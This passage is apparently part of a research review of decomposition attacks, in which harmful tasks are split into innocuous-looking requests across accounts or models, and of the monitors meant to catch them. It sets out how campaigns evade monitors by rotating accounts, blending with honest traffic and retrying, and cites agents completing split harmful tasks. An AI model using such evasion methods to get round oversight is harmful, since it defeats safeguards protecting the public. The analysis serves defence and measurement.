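The results for the practical monitors are less convincing. All the language-model monitors used the same small model, with two billion parameters, and read only the first 400 characters of each request. Every matched benign request opened with the same background text, so these monitors almost never reached the honest user's question. Sun and colleagues noticed this flaw themselves, and when they deleted the background text, the monitors' scores no longer separated attack requests from honest ones, as their theory predicts. However, they didn't rerun the full comparison. A stronger monitor that read whole requests might do better than those in the table, though under the same assumptions it could not beat the formula.

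The experiment also can't show that real attackers' requests look like honest ones, because Sun and colleagues assumed this when they designed it. For each piece, they treated each request in turn as the attacker's and the others as honest users'. This is a fair way to test what follows from the assumption. The more favourable studies bear on whether that assumption holds on a real service.

### Monitors that caught attacks across accounts

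The most direct challenge comes from *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026), an earlier system with the same lead author. *TwinGate* monitors requests without receiving any information about users. It uses a small language model trained to give similar embeddings to pieces of the same harmful task, even when the pieces concern different subjects. If a new request's embedding is close enough to that of an earlier request, the system blocks it. A second model recognises near-repeats of earlier requests and reuses the previous decision, which keeps false positives down.

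TwinGate intercepted at least one piece of more than 76 percent of the harmful tasks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2 percent. It caught these tasks at the second or third piece on average. It cut the attack success rate to 18 percent against attackers who adapted to it.

The harmless requests in this test were general instructions and parts of harmless projects, so few of them probably asked for the same thing as an attacker's piece. If an honest user sent such a request, the trained model would place it near the attacker's other pieces, because its only input is the text. In later tests by Sun and colleagues, TwinGate blocked nothing when it was held to both limits. This result doesn't cleanly refute TwinGate, because the first version they tested processed less than 5 percent of a typical request. A corrected version could usually tell requests for sensitive pieces from ordinary traffic,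 with an AUC of 0.78, but it did no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.50, at telling attackers' requests from matched benign ones.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) studies distillation, in which somebody collects a model's answers in order to pool them as training data for another model. Khilar developed several monitors on about a million real messages that people had sent to a public chatbot, treating each network address as an account. The final test used messages from 17 later weeks, which Khilar had not used in designing the monitors, with campaigns of 50 accounts planted among the real users.

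The monitors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of the weeks, with about 2 percent false alarms. Monitors that looked at each account separately had caught almost none in the earlier weeks. The best monitor still caught many campaigns that mixed in ordinary traffic. Campaigns designed to resemble honest users as closely as possible were nearly undetectable, but a small model trained on their answers gained at most 42 percent as much as one trained on answers from a simple campaign.

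Khilar attributes these results to similarities among honest users' requests. Students with the same homework ask about the same problems, and companies send similar requests from several accounts. A monitor can notice a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than every honest group that week. If an honest group that looks exactly like the campaign appears with probability π in a given week, and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most a share α of weeks, it can catch the campaign with probability at most α/π. With α at 1 percent and π at 20 percent, the maximum is 5 percent. This is the same difficulty as in the example of the museum's two mornings, but the limit has no effect if such groups appear in fewer than one week in a hundred, so a monitor can work when honest lookalikes are rare enough.

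False alarms weren't always rare. Groups of accounts that ran a standard mathematics test on a model, as an honest company might before buying access, triggered some of the monitors about as often as the simple campaigns did. The planted accounts also made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in each test of the monitors. When Khilar lowered their share to 2.5 percent or less, no monitor combined useful detection with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

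Distillation should also be easier to catch than decomposition because it goes on for longer. An attacker who needs only four answers to assemble something harmful can get them in an afternoon. The planted distillation campaigns sent about 1,640 requests a week, and even a small difference from honest traffic eventually reveals a campaign if it persists. The best possible test needs about ln(1/α)/K weeks on average, where α is the false-alarm rate and K is the difference in nats per week. With α at 1 percent and K at 0.5, that is about nine weeks.

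### Accounts, retries and lookalikes

The favourable results and the proof can all be correct because they make different assumptions, including about whether the accounts are really unconnected. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic traced the campaigns through network addresses, shared payment methods, coordinated timing and other data about the requests. It also compared the timing of one campaign with the accused company's public product plans. The proof doesn't cover this kind of evidence, because the evidence would differ between the two versions of the museum's morning.

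Even partial links can help a lot. When Khilar gave a monitor 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, the monitor found nearly all the others, though it also had the campaign's size, and Khilar set the thresholds with hindsight. But these successes may not carry over to decomposition, because four accounts leave far fewer payments and coincidences to compare than 24,000 do. Anthropic can also describe only the campaigns it detected, so its report doesn't show how many it missed. One network it found ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed the campaign's traffic with requests from unrelated customers, which makes it harder to tell which accounts are working together.

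The studies also differ in how they treat a refusal. In the evaluations of TwinGate and of Brown and colleagues' monitor, a task counts as caught once the monitor blocks one piece. Sun and colleagues let the attacker try again, often from a new account. Counting a single block as a catch is reasonable if a refusal leads to an investigation that ends the campaign, or if new accounts are expensive.

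The ratio of benign requests to attack requests for the same pieces may matter most. Sun and colleagues varied this ratio on the new kinds of task. With about twelve matched benign requests for each attack request, every policy that stayed within the limits let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on the first attempt and all of them by the second. With only one, the monitor that kept a running summary cut the success rate to 40 percent for one attempt, but the rate rose to 84 percent with five. Rare and specialised pieces are therefore easier to protect than common ones, even without any information about users.

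Density also affects how large the burden on honest users looks to a provider. In one of the replays by Sun and colleagues, matched benign requests made up 0.061 percent of all harmless traffic. A provider that knew the exact pieces could get complete protection against a known list of tasks by refusing a quarter of these matched requests. That would block less than 0.016 percent of all harmless requests, about a third of the refusal rate of Anthropic's newest classifiers. Sun and colleagues reject this measure because it hides the harm to the honest users who need those pieces, since a quarter of their requests for them would fail. A provider might still accept that for a few very dangerous subjects, especially if it offers these users another way to get approval. Nobody knows how close 0.061 percent is to the share on a real service.

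### The measurement that would decide

Public data can't settle whether a provider can know which answers will be combined. Collections of real conversations don't show who combined answers elsewhere, and they rarely show reliably which accounts belong to the same person. The main study uses 91 synthetic programming tasks, and Khilar planted the campaigns.

The most useful number would be r, the rate at which a monitor refuses an attacker's pieces divided by the rate at which it refuses honest requests for the same things. The proof assumes that nothing visible separates the two kinds of request, so r is 1. If r is larger, the limit for a single attempt becomes 1 − rB/D. With the median grouping and 1 percent of matched benign requests blocked, a ratio of 2 lowers the attack success rate from 80 to 60 percent, and a ratio of about 5 lowers it almost to zero. If honest users always arrive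 through new accounts, lowering it that far takes a ratio of about 17.5. In the tests on new kinds of task, Sun and colleagues tried 1,381 combinations of monitor and threshold, and the median ratio was 1.03. The monitor that kept a running summary had a higher median, 1.6, but never within the limits. Because Sun and colleagues had rotated the attacker's role, these figures are weak evidence about the ratio on real traffic.

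To measure it there, a provider needs attacks for which it knows from other evidence that somebody pooled the answers. It could use campaigns that it later traced through payments or network addresses, and hide that evidence from the monitor during the test. These campaigns would probably make the monitor look better than it is, because they include only attacks the provider caught. The provider could also hire testers to attempt harmless puzzles, like the museum's, from separate accounts amid live traffic. With either method, it would have to find honest requests for the same pieces and count how many requests of each kind the monitor refuses at the same threshold. It would also need to record how many of those honest users use new accounts, and how often they try again after a refusal.

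Khilar has published a program that providers can run on their own logs to measure part of this, namely how closely the activity of honest accounts coincides. Providers would need to measure it more than once, because it roughly doubled from one period to the next in the public log. A monitor that can pick out an attacker in one period may have to distinguish the attacker from many more similar honest accounts in another.

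## Whether a harmful task contains a part that can be withheld

Withholding the least requested piece of a task, such as the museum's list of rooms with clocks, stops an attack with the fewest wrongful refusals. If every dangerous task had a piece that almost nobody but attackers wanted, a provider could withhold that piece and answer everything else without needing to know who pools the answers.

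A safeguard can prevent a harmful task by withholding one essential part, even if it allows the others. Anthropic's first classifiers partly followed this principle, since they allowed school chemistry but not the purification of restricted chemicals.

The argument requires a piece that the attacker can't do without and that few honest people want. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) argue instead that many malicious tasks combine hard but benign parts with easy but malicious ones. An attacker then needs a capable model only for the benign parts, and a weak model without safeguards can do the rest. If so, the capable model's provider has no power to withhold the piece that few honest people want.

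### Counting the ways to reach a harmful result

An attacker can often do a task in more than one way. Let S₁, …, S_m be the sets of pieces that complete it, leaving out anything the attacker can get elsewhere, such as from a textbook or an open-weight model. Let w(p) be the number of honest requests for piece p. The provider has to choose a set H of pieces to withhold that contains at least one piece from every S. The cheapest choice minimises

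the sum of w(p) over all p in H, subject to H ∩ S_j ≠ ∅ for every j from 1 to m.

Computer scientists call this the weighted hitting set problem. The argument from an indispensable part amounts to the claim that this minimum is small for dangerous tasks.

As before, 60 honest visitors a day ask the museum about opening times, 30 about north-facing rooms and 10 about clocks. Suppose a second clue reveals that the prize's room also has a piano, and 25 honest visitors a day ask which rooms have one. Only one north-facing room has a piano, so the player can now find the prize by comparing the list of north-facing rooms with the list of rooms with pianos. No other new combination of lists singles out the room.

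| Situation | Sets that complete the task | Cheapest lists to withhold | Honest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First clue only | North, clocks and opening times | Clocks | 10 |
| Both clues | North, clocks and opening times; or north and pianos | North | 30 |
| A public floor plan shows which rooms face north | Clocks and opening times; or pianos | Clocks and pianos | 35 |
| The plan also shows the pianos | Clocks and opening times; or nothing at all | None would work | – |

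With both clues, withholding the clocks and the pianos would also stop the player, but the chatbot would refuse 35 honest questions instead of 30. So it can be better to withhold one common piece that several routes share than two rare ones. In the last row, the player no longer needs the chatbot, so refusing to answer achieves nothing.

In a real case resembling that row, a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to press reports that Brown and colleagues cite in their 2025 benchmark, he had asked ChatGPT, among other things, how fast certain ammunition travels and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Anyone can look up such facts, so refusing to answer probably wouldn't have hindered him much.

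Each additional route either leaves the minimum number of refusals unchanged or raises it. Sun and colleagues assumed one fixed list of pieces for each task, so if some of their tasks can be done in other ways, stopping every attack could take more refusals than they calculated. The provider must also know all the routes, because an attacker needs only one that was overlooked. A computer can easily find the best set of pieces to refuse when the list of routes is short, but nobody can be sure the list is complete.

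Nobody has measured how often dangerous tasks contain a piece that few benign requests need. Sun and colleagues' main collection leaves out 171 tasks that had a piece with fewer than ten matched benign requests, though withholding a piece would affect the fewest benign requests in these tasks. But language models wrote the benign requests, so the counts don't measure what real users want.

### What the weak model lacks

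Jones and colleagues tested their claim by pairing a capable model that refused malicious requests with a weak one that mostly complied. One test had 300 assignments, each to write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The capable model did the ordinary programming and the weak model did the rest. In another test, with 130 hacking tasks, the capable model solved only related harmless exercises, which the weak model then used as examples.

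| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Claude 3 Opus alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed programs | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed programs | Llama 2 13B | 0% | 0% | 4.0% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Splitting the work did little by itself. When Llama 2 70B did both parts of the programming task, it succeeded 3.3 percent of the time, so nearly all of the gain came from Claude's greater ability. Combining the models also works only if the weak model can do the malicious part, as the result for Llama 2 13B shows.

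These models are long out of date, and one language model wrote the tasks while another judged the results. Brown and colleagues also object that slightly newer models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, don't refuse the example tasks in the paper. An attacker would have no reason to split up a task that the capable model does on request.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* provides more recent evidence, from agents that work with databases, files and messages. It represents each harmful task as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose arrows show which steps need the results of others. It builds these graphs from a catalogue of 335 ordinary operations, such as querying a database or posting a message. A weak model based on Llama 3.1 8B, with its safeguards removed, refused none of the 253 tasks but also completed none.

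Seven stronger agents attempted the same tasks, first whole and then in parts, with a new conversation for each part. Six of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 percent of the whole tasks and completed at most 2.8 percent. When the tasks came in parts, these six refused at least one part in only 6 to 17 percent of the tasks and completed 43 to 68 percent.

The attacker in this test needed a capable agent, but only for ordinary office operations. A provider could block a task by withholding a necessary step, such as adding a row to a table, but honest companies need that step all the time. The harm comes from the details, for instance when the row is a backdated entry in an audit log. The researchers deliberately built the tasks from neutral steps, so the results show that such tasks exist but not that most real attacks are like them.

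### When splitting a task pays off

Splitting a task makes it harder, because whoever works on one piece can't see the others. An attacker has reason to do it only if a model refuses the whole task and the attacker can't complete it without that model. For their 2025 benchmark, Brown and colleagues looked for questions that met both conditions and found few. Of 4,800 candidates, several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answers to 4,042, and Claude models with safety training refused 1,227 of those. Only 50 of the refused questions on biology, and some on cybersecurity, were also too hard for two weak models, so an attacker wouldn't have needed the strong model for most of them.

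These are the questions on which splitting helped so much against GPT-5. The success rate rose further, to 50.6 percent, when the weak model had practised on harmless questions. Splitting lowered accuracy on an older test whose questions capable models usually answer directly. Glukhov and colleagues had used that test to measure how much information leaks, but Brown and colleagues consider it a poor stand-in for misuse because an attacker could just ask the question directly.

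Results were more mixed in the 2026 study of distributed agents by Brown and colleagues. The study mainly tested a monitor that compares accounts, but it also measured how many hard security exercises a weak coordinator could solve with stronger helpers.

| Exercises | Who did the work | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| First set (10) | gpt-oss-120b alone | 0% |
| First set | gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.2 helpers, purpose disguised | 36.7% |
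| First set | gpt-oss-120b with GPT-5.2 helpers, purpose not disguised | 40.0% |
| First set | GLM-5 alone | 90% |
| Second set (12) | GPT-5.2 alone | 44.4% |
| Second set | GPT-5.2, given the whole task by gpt-oss-120b | 41.7% |
| Second set | GPT-5.2, given pieces from a fixed plan | 27.8% |
| Second set | GPT-5.2, given pieces chosen one at a time | 63.9% |

In the first set, hiding the purpose from the helpers hurt the attacker's results very little. In the second, a fixed plan did worse than handing over the whole task, which fits the earlier finding that splitting hurts when the strong model is willing to help. But the pair did better than GPT-5.2 alone when the coordinator chose each piece based on the previous answers. Brown and colleagues conclude that the way the task was split contributed to the gain. The evidence for this is thin, since the two percentages represent 23 and 16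 successes in 36 runs on the same 12 exercises.

GLM-5, a newer open-weight model, solved 90 percent of the first set of exercises on its own, and disguised help from GPT-5.2 didn't raise that figure. OpenAI therefore has almost nothing left to withhold on these exercises from an attacker who has GLM-5. Withholding help can make a difference only on tasks that are too hard for the best open models.

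Brown and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that a provider's service can help even an attacker who has an equally good model. In their example, the attacker's computer produces one token per second and the provider's produces 100. But speed is useful for every kind of request, so a provider can't withhold it from attackers alone.

### What refusing some of the pieces achieves

In the 2025 biology test, GPT-5 answered only 48.3 percent of the pieces, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42.0 percent. Attacks tended to succeed more often against models that answered more pieces, so refusals helped. Even so, the attack on GPT-5 succeeded about 45 percent of the time. Guessing explains part of this, but the result also suggests that many of the unanswered pieces weren't essential. In another test, with GPT-4.1, accuracy rose as the attacker used more pieces.

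Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, tested a wider range of goals. They took 600 harmful goals from 12 fields and had a model without safeguards turn each one into five neutral questions. Different models answered the questions, and the first model combined the answers. Four language models then judged which of the results would be more useful for the harmful goal.

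DeepSeek's chat model refused 11.1 percent of the questions outright, and its answers were less useful. GPT-5.2 refused 1.8 percent outright and another 19.2 percent in part, and its answers remained competitive. Liao and colleagues explain that a partial refusal can still contain fragments that the attacker can use. If outright refusals were independent, the attacker would lose at least one of the five answers for 44 percent of the goals with DeepSeek and 9 percent with GPT-5.2. That would stop the attacker only if the remaining answers weren't enough.

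Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models could give answers that were more useful for the harmful goals. Liao and colleagues offer a theorem that helps to explain this. Let R be the probability that a model's answers add up to a forbidden result once someone combines them. Let R* be the same probability for answers drawn from the patterns in the training data, which the model learns to imitate. If Δᵢ measures in nats how far the model's answers to question i diverge from those patterns on average, then

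|R − R*| ≤ √(½(Δ₁ + … + Δ_k)).

With five questions and a divergence of 0.01 nats per question, R is within about 0.16 of R*. At 0.0001 nats per question, it is within about 0.016. So if the ingredients of a harmful result are scattered through the training data, R* may be high, and a model that imitates the data closely enough will have nearly the same risk.

The theorem doesn't imply that larger models are always more dangerous, because R can also approach R* from above. The bound is uninformative once the divergence reaches 0.4 nats per answer, since two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. It also applies poorly to models with strong refusal training, which moves their answers away from the patterns in the data. The comparison of real models is more direct evidence, although it relies on other models' judgments, which sometimes conflicted.

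A developer could also try to withhold a piece by leaving it out of the training data. Liao and colleagues tested a version of this with 100 harmless sets of instructions from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. They split the instructions into separate facts and put only the facts into the training text of several small models. The larger ones gave higher probabilities to the full instructions, which none of the models had seen. This is much less than being able to write the instructions out, but it suggests that deleting a document may not be enough if its contents remain scattered elsewhere.

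### Software

An attacker who assembles a program can run it at once, see whether it works and ask again if it doesn't. In the 2026 study of distributed agents, a checking tool regularly tested whether the exercise was solved. With such feedback, an attacker loses little from a wrong answer and can more easily find another way when a provider withholds something.

Agents' current failures on split tasks also offer little reassurance. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, refusals accounted for at most 32 percent of these failures. In the rest, the agents tried and made mistakes, which better agents may avoid. However, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently because the larger models overthought the tasks.

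In a software attack, the best candidate for an indispensable part is probably knowledge of a specific unfixed flaw. Few people need to know about any one flaw, but they include the maintainers who have to fix it. Withholding knowledge of one flaw also isn't enough if the attacker can use another.

### Biology and chemistry

In biology and chemistry, an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and can't test a piece of advice in seconds. OpenAI notes that AI has made the most visible progress in fields such as mathematics, where people can check ideas without physical experiments, while most advances in biology depend on laboratory work.

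Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology tasks that they could do entirely on a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered questions over two months, and 47 with scientific training and programming experience did longer tasks. Those who could use language models did better than those who had only the internet, and sometimes better than experts.

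Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, moved the comparison to a real laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The models had no safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together model the production of a virus. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without.

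The trial had too few successes to rule out a moderate benefit. The group with language models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A combined analysis estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

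One reading is that practical skill is the essential part, and that no chatbot can supply it. Test scores from the time are consistent with this. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties by early 2025, but it was unclear whether novices could turn such knowledge into results.

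*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, gives another explanation. In November 2026 they and a colleague published an analysis of the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice, so the participants also lacked accurate information. They report that 2026 models give more accurate advice, so the trial may understate how much a current model would help.

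Current models are still clearly weak at choosing the next step in laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them to choose what to do next. The best agents met about 41 percent of the criteria. They did much better at interpreting earlier experiments, and they often had relevant knowledge that they used only after a one-sentence hint. An expert could give such a hint, but a novice probably couldn't.

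In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their co-authors, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, warn against relying on would-be attackers' inexperience for protection. They argue that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. Universities teach these skills to many honest students, so they may be necessary without being rare.

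Restricted materials are a better example of a part that can be withheld. If every route to a harmful result requires a material that few honest people buy, sellers can stop the attack by checking their customers, whatever a chatbot has explained. This works even if nobody knows who is combining chatbot answers, but it fails if the attacker can make the material or find a substitute.

An AI provider can withhold accurate advice on the few subjects where mistakes are most likely to make a novice fail. Few users of a general chatbot need that advice, so the total number of refusals can be small. But nearly all the refusals affect professional biologists, as with Fable 5, unless the provider gives these biologists separate access.

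## How far the comparison with software exploits holds

A check that blocks a jump into the middle of a function inconveniences no honest user, because a correct program never makes such a jump. But withholding accurate laboratory advice can delay a biologist's work. The comparison with software is therefore a better guide to how attacks succeed than to how much stopping them would hinder legitimate users.

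### Where the comparison holds

In both fields, checking the parts reveals little about the whole. In *Exploit Programming*, Bratus, Locasto and colleagues (2011) describe an attack as a program for a computer that nobody meant to build, which they call a weird machine. The program's instructions are pieces of the target's own code, and the attacker controls their order by choosing the input. These pieces can be ordinary. Many programs, for example, keep lists of free memory and update them by copying numbers from one place to another. An attacker who corrupts such a list can choose which number the update copies and where it goes. Bratus and colleagues conclude that trustworthiness is a property of the composed system, so a well-written server is hardly trustworthy if it relies on a faulty library.

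The whole can also become dangerous when one part stays the same but another changes. Bratus and colleagues recall an old hoax warning that merely reading a certain e-mail would harm the computer. Experts rightly dismissed it at the time, because e-mail was plain text. A few years later, e-mail programs could run code inside messages, and the same experts were telling people not to open messages from strangers. Similarly, a chatbot's answer can become dangerous if a new open-weight model supplies the pieces attackers previously lacked.

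A defence that permits a broad class of steps leaves attackers room within that class. When control-flow integrity (CFI) limited indirect calls to the starts of functions, attackers turned to chaining whole functions. Jacobs and colleagues report that many exploits still seem possible this way, especially in C++ programs with many small functions. Similarly, an attacker who decomposes a harmful task sends only requests that a filter classifies as harmless. *Weird machines, exploitability, and provable unexploitability* (Dullien, 2017) compares a defence against one attack technique to a ban on one idiom in a programming language. Once attackers find a substitute, they can reuse it.

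When a defence covers only some methods of attack, attackers switch to others. Some researchers built defences that check a program only when it writes to memory, assuming this would be enough to prevent corruption. Jacobs and colleagues explain that attackers can also do damage by making the program read the wrong value. Anthropic's output classifier had a comparable gap when it judged answers without seeing the requests. There are also gaps between companies, since a piece that one provider refuses may be available from another.

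Removing a flaw also works better than trying to stop people from exploiting it, as Rust shows for memory errors. Agents can be hijacked because the model receives its user's instructions and an outsider's text in the same stream, much as older computers kept code and input in the same memory with no tag to tell them apart. CaMeL removes part of this flaw by keeping outside text away from the model that plans, but a malicious user doesn't need the flaw to cause harm.

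### Intended states and weird states

Dullien defines a weird machine precisely, starting from the intended machine, which is a complete description of the states a program should have and how each input should move it between them. The real program runs on a processor whose memory can hold far more configurations than this description includes. Some correspond to intended states or occur briefly during transitions between them, and Dullien calls the rest weird states. A weird machine results when the program keeps processing input from a weird state, and an exploit is a series of inputs that makes it break one of the intended machine's security rules.

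By this definition, decomposition involves no weird machine. When the museum's chatbot lists the north-facing rooms, the clocks or the opening times, it does what the museum intended. A jailbreak is closer to Dullien's definition because it produces behaviour the developers tried to rule out.

The looser idea in *Exploit Programming*, that an attacker computes with someone else's components, fits decomposition better. But a software exploit runs the attacker's program on the target's own processor, whereas in decomposition the attacker gets only the parts from the provider and can run the program anywhere.

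### Provable unexploitability

Dullien also proved that a program can be safe from an attacker who has already corrupted its memory. His proof uses a small server that stores up to 5,000 pairs of passwords and secrets, and gives a secret to anyone who sends the matching password. A password is a 32-bit number, so a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right. The attacker may pause the server once, at any moment, and flip any single bit of its memory outside a few protected registers.

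Dullien wrote the server in two ways. One version keeps the pairs in linked lists, in which each entry contains the address of the next. By changing one address, the attacker can make the server misread where an entry begins, and then obtain another user's secret with a few ordinary requests. The other version uses a plain table, and Dullien proved that an attacker who cannot flip a bit could do just as well against it with at most 10,000 extra requests. The flipped bit therefore adds no more than about 0.0002 percentage points to the chance of success. The two versions differ in security because of how they store data. Even perfect CFI would make no difference to either, because the attacker never redirects the program.

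The proof requires an exact description of the intended machine, an exact security rule and a definition of what the attacker can do. An agent with a few tools can have all three, at least for its actions, and the proof about LEANGUARD's checking program is a step in that direction. A general assistant has no complete description of its intended behaviour. As Dullien points out, nobody can define a flaw in a program without some idea of what the program would do without flaws.

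Dullien compares an attacker who has an extra power with one who lacks it, and shows that the second can do almost as well. An AI provider does have a way to use the same form of argument. It could try to show that attackers without access to its model can do almost as well as those with access. The museum could show this easily if its chatbot only repeated what was on a floor plan in the entrance hall. For a capable general model, the claim will often be false, because attackers benefit from the same help that honest users pay for.

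### Where the comparison fails

The table compares CFI with safeguards for a general assistant and for an agent that has a fixed set of tools.

| Question | Program with CFI | General assistant | Agent with fixed tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a list of permitted steps? | Yes, computed from the program, though it usually permits too much | No | Yes, if the operator writes one |
| Where do the pieces come together? | On the machine that runs the checks | Often on the attacker's computer | In the agent's session, if the harm is an action by the agent |
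| Do honest users need the forbidden steps? | No, apart from errors in the list or the code | Often | Sometimes |
| Can developers remove the cause? | Yes, by preventing memory errors | No, because the cause is general usefulness | Partly, by leaving out tools |

The lack of a list of permitted uses is a problem in principle for a general assistant. A compiler can work out roughly where each call may go because the programmer has already written down what the program does, but nobody has written down what people may do with an assistant. Such a list would also have to include purposes, since a penetration tester and a thief can ask the same question.

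Where the pieces come together depends on what the attacker wants. In return-oriented programming, the attacker wants control of a particular machine, for instance to read its files, and so has to run the chain there, where the defender can check it. Someone who uses decomposition usually wants knowledge or a finished program, which is just as useful on another computer. But if the harm is a payment from a company's account, only an agent with access to that account can make it, so the attacker can't assemble it elsewhere. The defender loses this advantage if the harm lies in what the agent reveals, because a user could still ask for the payroll one employee at a time and put it together at home.

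CFI also stops some working programs by mistake, but developers can correct most of these cases permanently. A biologist whose question is blocked because it resembles an attacker's can't change the question and still get the answer they need.

For an agent with fixed tools, the first two differences largely disappear. The third shrinks as the agent's job gets narrower. An airline's agent can do without many steps that a general assistant's users need, but an accountant who sends payroll figures to a tax adviser still needs the same combination of steps as a thief. An operator can deal with the fourth only by removing tools that honest users can spare. These results fit the proof by Sun and colleagues, who list restricted tools, sandboxes and controlled release among the measures to which its limit does not apply. They add that such measures make access harder for honest users.

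### Published statistics and the privacy budget

In one respect, decomposition is more like a problem statistical agencies face than like a software exploit. The agencies publish figures that look harmless individually, and they never see who combines them. If a company announces that 31 of its employees earn more than €50,000, and then that 30 do excluding Dan, the two figures together reveal that Dan earns more than €50,000, though neither does alone.

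About twenty years ago, Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that anyone who publishes enough reasonably accurate statistics about a dataset lets others reconstruct part of it. Desfontaines recounts in *Research highlights* that people outside universities mostly ignored the theorem until the US Census Bureau attacked its own published tables from the 2010 census. The bureau's researchers found they could reconstruct more than 97 million records with complete certainty. Critics had replied that smaller releases should be safe, but later work showed that an attacker can sometimes be certain about individual records even when many different reconstructions fit the published figures.

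Differential privacy, which researchers developed in response, doesn't try to find out who combines the figures. It limits how much all of them together can reveal about any one person. Let M be a procedure that adds random noise to statistics, D a database, and D′ the same database without one person's record. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

for every such pair, in either order, and every set S of possible results. The result can therefore change the odds that someone's record is in the database by a factor of at most e^ε.

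The limits for separate statistics add up. If ten counts each have ε = 0.1, each can change the odds by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.105. These factors multiply, so all ten counts together can change the odds by a factor of at most e^1, or about 2.72. An attacker who thought there was a 50 percent chance that Dan's record was included could end up at most 73 percent sure.

The total is called a budget for this reason. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares it to money that a designer must divide among the parts of a system. Giving one part a larger share makes it more accurate but leaves less for the others, so the designer must judge which parts matter most. OpenDP, a project that develops privacy software, describes a scheme in which the system subtracts each query's ε from the remaining budget and does not answer a query whose ε is more than what remains.

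A common method adds noise with an average size of 1/ε to each count. With a total budget of 1, the errors are as follows.

| Counts published | ε for each count | Average error in each count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 person |
| 10 | 0.1 | 10 people |
| 100 | 0.01 | 100 people |

An error of 100 hardly matters in a count of two million people, but it makes a count of 31 employees useless. More refined accounting can reduce the noise in return for a slightly weaker guarantee, but it can't remove the conflict between giving accurate answers and answering many questions, which *Why Privacy Needs Composition* calls inherent. A system can prevent people from averaging the noise away by giving the same noisy answer whenever a question is repeated, but an attacker can get around this by asking many different questions.

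All questions about the data count against a single budget, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how many people ask or whether they share their answers. It would be the same on the museum's morning with three friends as on its morning with three strangers.

### Why dangerous knowledge is hard to budget

Glukhov and colleagues modeled their leakage cap on this approach. They note that early attempts to anonymize data removed only names and other identifiers, and failed because combinations of the remaining details still identified people. They consider it a similar mistake to filter answers one at a time. But dangerous knowledge lacks several features that make a budget work for statistics.

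The first is a clear definition of what to protect. Differential privacy protects each person's record, whatever the record contains and whatever the attacker already knows. The cap on leakage holds only for the questions and prior beliefs that the provider lists, and the provider must also separate dangerous conclusions from acceptable ones. If an attacker becomes certain of a wrong answer, the usual measure of information counts that as a leak. Glukhov and colleagues use a measure that counts only movement towards the forbidden answer.

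Statistics can also remain useful with noise added, because the useful fact is about a group while the secret is about one person. A census table, for example, is still useful if a count is off by ten. In a scientific answer, the useful fact and the dangerous one may be the same number, so noise that misleads an attacker would also mislead an honest scientist.

The accounting fails without noise. An exact list of the museum's twelve north-facing rooms rules out the other 28 completely, and no finite ε allows a result that is possible in one case and impossible in another. Their averaged measure gives each list a finite score, but the provider can't simply add the scores, because the three lists reveal far more together than separately.

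A shared budget would also run out quickly. Suppose a provider wants to leak no more than 1 nat about a forbidden question over a million requests, and a single answer could leak as much as 2 nats. The safeguard that returns either the real answer or a blank would then give users a real answer one time in two million, even in the favourable case where the leaks add up. The provider would have to apply the safeguard to every request that might bear on the question, including requests from people who have no interest in it.

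Giving each account its own budget solves that problem but lets an attacker start again with a new account. Sun and colleagues found the same dilemma in the records that monitors keep, where per-account state "can split a coalition, while global state can merge users".

A statistical agency often holds the only copy of the records it protects, but an AI provider does not control every source of dangerous knowledge. That knowledge is partly in textbooks, open-weight models and other companies' answers, and no one tracks how much a user has gathered from all of them. A disclosure budget is more realistic for a secret that one organisation holds and can describe, such as the payroll data behind an agent. The operator could let the agent give out totals with random noise added, and deduct the information each total reveals from a fixed budget.

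### Secrets in released documents

Governments face the same problem when they declassify documents. Readers can combine several releases with what they already know and infer a secret that no single document contains, which archivists call mosaicing. Governments can only remove passages, because they are supposed to release true text and so can't add noise.

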